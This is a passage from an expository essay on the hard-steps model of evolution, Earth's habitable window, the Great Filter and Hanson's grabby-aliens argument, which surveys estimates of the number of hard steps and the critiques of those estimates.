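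The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how this could happen. Plants and algae photosynthesize with structures descended from bacteria that another cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated that merger as unique. But *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from a different line of bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. It makes proteins and sends them into these structures, which is a hallmark of a true organelle. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, while the older merger led to more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the merger had happened twice.

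This makes lost cases believable, but it doesn't show that there were any for the five candidates. It also counts somewhat against blocking, because *Paulinella* succeeded in a world already full of algae. Its ancestor was already a eukaryote, with cell machinery that may not have existed when the first eukaryotes formed, so the merger that produced them could have been far harder.

Human intelligence may also not be unique. Crows and octopuses use tools, and our ancestors may have driven other intelligent species, such as Neanderthals, to extinction. But Neanderthals shared nearly all of our evolutionary history, so they are poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily in species distantly related to us.

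*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that some transitions were improbable. It focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language, which the list of five includes only as parts of larger transitions. A cell reads its genes with machinery that those same genes describe. The code is useless without this machinery, which can't be rebuilt without the code, so the two have to emerge together and remain stable despite errors. The paper conjectures that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to such a pair. The difficulty is real, but a crude code with unreliable machinery might have been useful enough for natural selection to improve it gradually.

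Showing that a transition could have been common does not establish that it was. The calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues does not rely on the transitions being unique, so doubts about their uniqueness do not affect it.

### What delays leave of Carter's argument

Fixed delays shorten the window just as easy steps do. If they take a total time Δ, Carter's model still applies to the remaining T − Δ, and the average time left after the last hard step is (T − Δ)/(n+1).

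Watson combines improbable steps with delays caused by slow environmental change. Besides the 0.5 Gyr that oxygen took to build up, at least another 1 Gyr passed between the first eukaryotes and the upheavals that preceded large animals. Watson suggests that fungi and algae eventually colonized the land and sped up the weathering of rock, which removed carbon dioxide and set off severe ice ages, though the movement of continents is another proposed cause. Allowing for 1.5 Gyr of delay lowers Watson's best estimate of n, the number of hard steps, from four to between two and three. The likely candidates are photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans, though Watson considers eukaryotes doubtful because they appeared fairly soon after oxygen rose.

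The next table applies the same formula to a window that opened 4.2 Gyr ago.

| Total delay | Best-fitting n with 1 Gyr left | Best-fitting n with 1.86 Gyr left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 Gyr | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 Gyr | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3.8 Gyr | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the last row, all the time before oxygen neared its modern level counts as delay. Humans then arrived between a fifth and a third of the way through the time open to them, so their arrival was not late. This doesn't show that the final step was easy, because a wait of 0.4 Gyr is at most about twice as probable under the best-fitting expected wait as under an arbitrarily long one. Watson treats the human step as hard because a technological species could apparently have evolved at any time in the last 0.5 Gyr.

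In a post updated in February 2025, Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues that the gaps between transitions resemble the time Earth has left to support life. Their account does not explain why, if oxygen set the pace, it took about as long to build up as the Sun takes to make Earth uninhabitable. Carter originally raised the same question about evolution.

One answer is that the time oxygen takes to build up varies a lot between planets. Some would become breathable much sooner than Earth did and some never would, and observers would evolve only on planets where it happened in time. Earth could then be a slow but unremarkable case. Mills and colleagues say that nobody knows whether Earth's pace was fast, typical or slow. Until that is known, the coincidence is only weak evidence against their account.

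Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of a late rise in oxygen. In this version of their model, vertebrates could reach land no earlier than 0.8 Gyr ago, and intelligence could evolve only after they reached it 0.34 Gyr ago. This gave fast rates more weight, but over 60 percent of the weight stayed on rates that give a chance of success below 1 in 10¹².

Like the paper's main results, that 60 percent figure depends mainly on the prior's upper limit for the waits. With two steps in a window of about 1.8 Gyr, the chance falls that low only if the expected waits are extremely long, such as more than a million Gyr each. If the prior stopped at a million Gyr, the figure would drop to zero.

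The published figure also looks too high for the prior the paper describes. With waits limited to 10¹⁰ Gyr, as the paper states, the calculation puts about 5 percent of the weight below 1 in 10¹² before the dates are taken into account and about 26 percent after. The paper's main results may be too high for the same reason. The test shows that late oxygen is compatible with extremely improbable steps, but it is not much evidence for them.

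### Catastrophes

Evolution may also have been slow because disasters kept setting it back. In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009), Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević argue that events such as gamma-ray bursts and global ice ages can reset evolution on a planet, so the chance of intelligence need not rise steadily with time. If bursts affect large parts of the galaxy and become rarer as it ages, many planets would get their first long quiet period at about the same time. In the simple models of *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007), sufficiently destructive bursts link the biological and astrophysical timescales on a significant number of planets.

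Catastrophic setbacks to evolution cannot easily explain why intelligence arrived late on Earth. All known life descends from an ancestor that probably lived about 4.2 Gyr ago, so no catastrophe since then has forced evolution to start over. Smaller setbacks may have caused the delay, but anyone proposing this would need to identify advances that life made, lost and had to make again.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, kept the hard steps in Carter's model and added setbacks. If disasters wipe out complex life about once every 0.1 Gyr, any further hard step that does follow must usually come within about 0.1 Gyr of complex life arising, before the next disaster. If disasters hit complex life harder than simple life, making the later stages more fragile, the hard steps bunch towards the present.

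Setbacks of this kind weaken the usual objection to candidate hard steps that lie close together in time. Several advances of the last 0.5 Gyr could all have been hard, and estimates of n based on even spacing could be too low. Setbacks also make success rarer, so they do not support the view that intelligence is common.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Mills and colleagues propose two lines of research on Earth's past. One would look for signs that supposedly unique transitions happened more than once, and for evidence of blocking where they did not. The other would work out what conditions each transition needed, including oxygen, temperature, acidity and nutrients, and when Earth first met them. A transition that came long after all its known requirements were met would be a better candidate for a hard step.

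Another proposed test is to look at the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If the origin of life is hard, signs of life should be rare. If life starts easily but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is hard, there may be many planets with simple life but few with oxygen. If there are no hard steps, both oxygen and signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly not find a planet with an atmosphere like the one Earth has had for the last 2 billion years.

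Oxygen together with methane would be much stronger evidence of life than oxygen alone, because the two gases react and something must keep replacing them. A planet can gain oxygen without life when starlight splits water and the hydrogen escapes to space. Finding both gases on several planets would suggest that photosynthesis was not a hard step, but we would learn little about eukaryotes or intelligence. Finding neither would be harder to interpret because, as Mills and colleagues allow, oxygen may build up more slowly on other planets, or never.

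## The Great Filter and grabby aliens

The estimates so far come from the history of one planet, and people disagree about whether they apply to any other.

### From Earth to other planets

The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver sees no reason to expect human-like intelligence elsewhere, but he doesn't think we can judge how common it is from the dates of Earth's transitions. Eukaryotes, sex and human-like intelligence arose only in our own line of descent. On continents without human ancestors, nothing like a human evolved in tens of millions of years. Lineweaver regards "advanced life" as a group with one member, so he thinks we can learn nothing about other planets from its timing on Earth.

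In a published reply, Hanson argues that if the chance of reaching our level varies from planet to planet, the planets that succeed are mostly those with a fairly good chance. He treats Earth as a random member of that group and concludes that its chance should be close to what is typical for successful planets.

Second, none of the roughly 200 billion stars in our galaxy has produced a civilization visible across the whole galaxy. Hanson assumes that a civilization at our level has at least a one in a million chance of becoming that visible within 10 million years. Even if the expected number of visible civilizations were as high as a thousand and we happened to see none, the average star would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of having reached our level.

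The first point doesn't make Earth typical of planets in general. Intelligence is more likely to appear on the better planets, so most planets should have a worse chance than Earth did. If Earth's chance was tiny, the usual chance is probably smaller still, so Lineweaver's objection doesn't support the view that intelligence is common.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount a more difficult objection from Carl Sagan, that many unlikely routes to intelligence could together make intelligence likely. They argue that observers should expect to find themselves on the easiest common route, but this doesn't rule out a vast number of routes as hard as ours. If those routes were open on Earth, however, one of them should have succeeded early. For Sagan's objection to hold, they would have to work only on other kinds of planet.

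### The Great Filter

Hanson's 1998 essay begins with the observation that none of the billion trillion (10²¹) stars in the part of the universe whose past we can see seems to have produced a civilization that spread visibly through space. Hanson expects that some civilizations would spread if they could, because life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and a few willing colonists are enough even if everyone else stays at home. He also expects colonists to change what they colonize, for example by turning asteroids into solar collectors.

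We see no expanding civilizations, so at least one step between dead matter and such a civilization must be very improbable. The Great Filter is the total improbability of all the steps. If there are other routes to an expanding civilization, the filter on our route must be even larger, because all the routes together have produced nothing we can see.

Hanson suggested that eleven steps might account for the Great Filter. Nine are the hard steps estimated from the fossil record, and the other two are getting the right planet around the right star and not destroying ourselves soon. If each step cuts the odds by a factor of 100 on average, together they cut them by a factor of 10²², enough to leave 10²¹ stars without an expanding civilization. With the 10²⁴ stars that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume, the average factor would have to be about 150 to bring the expected number of successes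 down to one.

Hanson equated a factor of 100 for a hard step with an expected wait of about 30 Gyr, which looks too short. By the power law for ordered steps, nine steps with expected waits of 30 Gyr each would have about a 3 in 10¹³ chance of all finishing within a 5.2 Gyr window, whereas nine factors of 100 give a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸. To lower the chance to 1 in 10¹⁸, the expected wait for each step would have to be about 125 Gyr, or about 74,000 Gyr if there were only four hard steps.

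The dates of past transitions fit both very long expected waits and shorter ones, so the hard steps model allows past steps to account for nearly all of the filter but doesn't show that they do. For example, if there were four hard steps with expected waits of 20 Gyr each, about one suitable planet in 6,500 would complete them, and almost all of the filter would have to be somewhere else.

### Why finding life would be bad news

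The lack of visible alien civilizations sets a minimum size for the filter, so if one step turns out to be easy, the others must be harder than we thought. Some of those harder steps may be ahead of us, so Hanson concluded that finding life elsewhere would be bad news if it had arisen independently of life on Earth.

Suppose most of the filter is equally likely to be at the origin of life, at a later step in our past, or ahead of us. Finding microbes on Mars with a separate origin would rule out the first possibility and raise the probability of the third from 1/3 to 1/2. Microbes related to us would be much weaker evidence, since meteorites could have carried them between the planets. A radio signal from another civilization would be much worse news than microbes, especially if it came from nearby, because it would suggest that every step up to our level is fairly easy.

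Hanson treats whatever is still ahead as a try-once step. A hard step usually takes hundreds of millions of years on the planets that pass it, as the earlier ones did. We would be grabby if we expanded fast and visibly through space and stopped others from arising where we had spread. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson expects that if we ever become grabby, we will do so in far less than a million years. If so, we face a few short delays and perhaps a single chance, which we could lose by destroying ourselves or by permanently banning expansion.

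This is a problem for the view that Earth's transitions needed only the right environment. Hanson estimates that a grabby civilization appears about once per million galaxies. If none of the steps behind us was hard, some try-once step must be extraordinarily improbable. Mills and colleagues predict that without hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. That puts the improbable step ahead of us, unless Earth-like planets are themselves extremely rare. Failing that step need not mean extinction. In his essay, Hanson allows that interstellar travel may be much harder than it looks, in which case we could survive for a long time but never get far.

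### Why we seem early

Humans arrived late in Earth's habitable window but may have arrived very early in the history of the universe. If the chance of intelligence grows as the nth power of the time available, where n is the number of hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 1,000 Gyr is 200ⁿ times as likely to produce it as one habitable for 5 Gyr. That is a factor of 200 for one hard step, 40,000 for two and 1.6 billion for four.

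Red dwarfs are common, small, dim stars that burn their fuel slowly, and a typical one lasts about 1,000 Gyr. If their planets stay habitable for anything like that long, most observers should live around red dwarfs, far in the future. We instead live around a yellow star, only 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang.

To measure how early we are, Hanson and colleagues added up the chances over stars of different ages. In their model, the rate at which civilizations arise at date t is proportional to

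∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ ρ(b) S(t − b) db,

where b is the date a star forms, ρ(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form at that date, and S(t − b) is the share of planets still habitable at that age. The first factor comes from the power law. The table gives upper limits on the share of civilizations that arise before today, across the assumptions about star formation and small stars that they tried.

| Hard steps | Longest habitable window of any planet | Share arising before today |
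|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 Gyr | Under 11 percent |
| 3 | 15 Gyr | Under 10 percent |
| 2 | 20 Gyr | Under 13 percent |

These windows are short compared with the lifetimes of most stars. If the longest windows exceed 1,000 Gyr and planets around small stars are as suitable as any others, we are in the earliest 1 percent, however many hard steps there are.

One explanation is that planets around red dwarfs are poorly suited to complex life. They orbit close to their stars, so one side may always face the star, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that longer windows alone would favour red dwarfs by 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, depending on the number of transitions. They predict that something else makes red dwarf systems more than 10,000 times less habitable than ours, and think climate models should be able to test this.

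*Solar Hegemony* (2025) concludes that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us, because our star is not a red dwarf and we arrived early. Brewer and colleagues point out a gap in this kind of inference. We might find ourselves around a yellow star because civilizations there have more people, even if those civilizations are no more common. This could explain a modest preference for yellow stars, but explaining a factor of 10,000 would require their civilizations to be 10,000 times as populous.

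Hanson and colleagues raise a different doubt, about the usual reasons for ruling out small stars. Those reasons assume that intelligence must evolve much as it did on Earth, but many planets are covered by deep oceans, where flares and a permanent night side would matter much less. Making small stars somewhat less suitable isn't enough to remove the puzzle, which requires ruling out nearly all of them.

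### Expanding civilizations as a deadline

Hanson and colleagues propose instead that civilizations like ours can only arise early. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no new civilization can start after that, so our date is typical among those of the civilizations that do arise.

The model assumes that grabby civilizations all expand at the same speed and never die out. The chance that one has started in a given small region by time t after the Big Bang grows as (t/k)ⁿ, unless another reaches the region first. The three numbers to estimate are the expansion speed, k and n.

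- The power n comes from Earth's history. The time Earth has left points to about 4 hard steps and the early origin of life to about 12. They take 6 as a cautious middle estimate, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- The timescale k comes from today's date. They assume that if we became grabby soon, our date would be a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. This fixes k to within about a factor of two.
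- The speed comes from the empty sky. On average, when a grabby civilization starts, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see their territory as huge patches in the sky. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so civilizations like ours rarely see them coming. This implies more than half the speed of light.

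The power n depends on the kinds of steps as well as their number. In *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson argues that a try-once step adds nothing to n, an ordinary hard step adds one, and some steps add more. If a species needed both the right stomach and the right eyes, and evolution produced new kinds of each at a steady rate, the chance of having both would grow as t², so that step would add two.

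Hanson and colleagues scattered possible starting points for civilizations at random through simulated space, with dates that followed the power law. They then deleted every starting point that an earlier civilization would already have reached. Changing the speed or the timescale only stretches the resulting pattern, so n alone determines its shape.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies the paper assumes, neighbouring civilizations would be very roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart. If our descendants expanded, they would meet another grabby civilization in about 0.2 to 2 billion years.

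The model also implies that quiet civilizations, those that never become grabby, are rare in our galaxy unless they vastly outnumber grabby ones. With n at 6, we should expect at least one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio must exceed 10 million, even if each quiet civilization lasts a million years. Someone who gives humanity a 1 percent chance of becoming grabby should therefore expect searches of our galaxy to find nobody. SIA weakens this conclusion because it favours higher ratios of quiet to grabby civilizations, with more civilizations at our stage and a smaller chance that any of them expands.

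### If there are few hard steps or short windows

The case for a deadline is weaker if n is small. The longest recent estimates of Earth's remaining time suggest about two hard steps, and Watson's 1.5 Gyr of delay would lower that number further. The estimate of 6 depends heavily on how early life began. If life began early because it starts easily, as Kipping argues, its early date is not evidence for many hard steps.

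Having few hard steps doesn't explain why we appeared so early if some planets stay habitable for thousands of Gyr, since even one hard step favours those planets. Short habitable windows explain it better. If no planet stays habitable much longer than Earth, civilizations can't appear long after their stars form. We would then be only mildly early and would have little reason to expect a deadline. Grabby civilizations could still exist, but we could no longer infer from our date that they are common.

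If grabby aliens do exist, a smaller number of hard steps, n, means that they start at more widely spread dates, each hold more galaxies and take longer to meet. But these predictions are less reliable, because a single power law approximates a whole region poorly when n is small and windows are short. Hanson and colleagues also give a reason not to lower n too far. Their treatment of the universe's expansion understates the effective power by a factor of about three, so a region could behave as if n were 6 even if planets typically needed only two hard steps.

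### Does our early date point to grabby aliens?

Future civilizations can make our early date typical of all the dates at which civilizations arise, but they can't cause us to arrive early. Our date is therefore evidence for them only if we should expect to be typical, which is called the self-sampling assumption. Hanson and colleagues apply this assumption to civilizations that are not yet grabby.

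Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and tried different assumptions. Under SIA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1 percent, and Cook concluded that we should be almost certain of many grabby civilizations in our future. Under the self-sampling assumption, that probability was between 68 and 95 percent, depending on the prior. If planets have short habitable windows, our arrival date is already fairly typical, so Cook's results mostly favoured short windows over a deadline.

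Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook's priors favoured this answer. Cook's median for the longest habitable window was about 10 Gyr, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 Gyr. Cook's priors for n were also low. When Cook tried a median of 500 Gyr, there was still a 60 percent probability of fewer than one grabby civilization per observable universe. Hanson answered that civilizations this rare set no deadline, so those cases naturally favour short windows. A deadline remains an alternative explanation.

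That seems right, but a deadline explains less than it first appears to because, as Cook noted, a long-lived planet still has an advantage before the deadline. If the universe became habitable 5 Gyr after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 Gyr, such a planet can have 15 Gyr to produce intelligence, three times as long as a planet with a 5 Gyr window. With six hard steps, it is 729 times as likely to produce intelligence.

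Hanson and colleagues' calculations suggest a similar problem with the age of the Sun. If some windows last more than about 20 Gyr, fewer than 10 percent of the civilizations that have arisen by now should have a star as young as ours, unless n is about 4 or less. A future deadline can't explain this. Hanson and colleagues suggest either that n is low or that some hard steps happened on an older planet before life reached Earth. A low n would weaken the case for a deadline, and an origin on an older planet would require life to survive a journey between stars.

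It also matters which observers we compare ourselves with. Grabby civilizations could contain vastly more observers than young ones like ours. If we should expect to be typical of all observers, it is surprising that we don't live in a grabby civilization, and the more such civilizations there are, the more surprising it is. When Cook included their observers, the probability that we are alone was still between 64 and 92 percent. Leaving those observers out isn't obviously wrong, but anyone who argues from our early date needs to justify it.

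*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses a simpler model of expansion, arguing that critics can dismiss a whole theory over one doubtful assumption. It suggests that this has happened to grabby aliens. Its model also has three parameters, but the number of hard steps is not one of them.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that expanding civilizations may be common enough to matter but disputes that they would be easy to see. A civilization using most of a galaxy's energy would turn much of the galaxy's starlight into waste heat. One survey looked for such galaxies and found no obvious cases, which is evidence against very wasteful civilizations but not against frugal ones.

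Hanson and colleagues agree that the changes could be subtle. In that case, we can't infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Expansion could be much slower, and the borders of alien territory might already be visible from Earth. Astronomers could look for them as long circular arcs across the sky.
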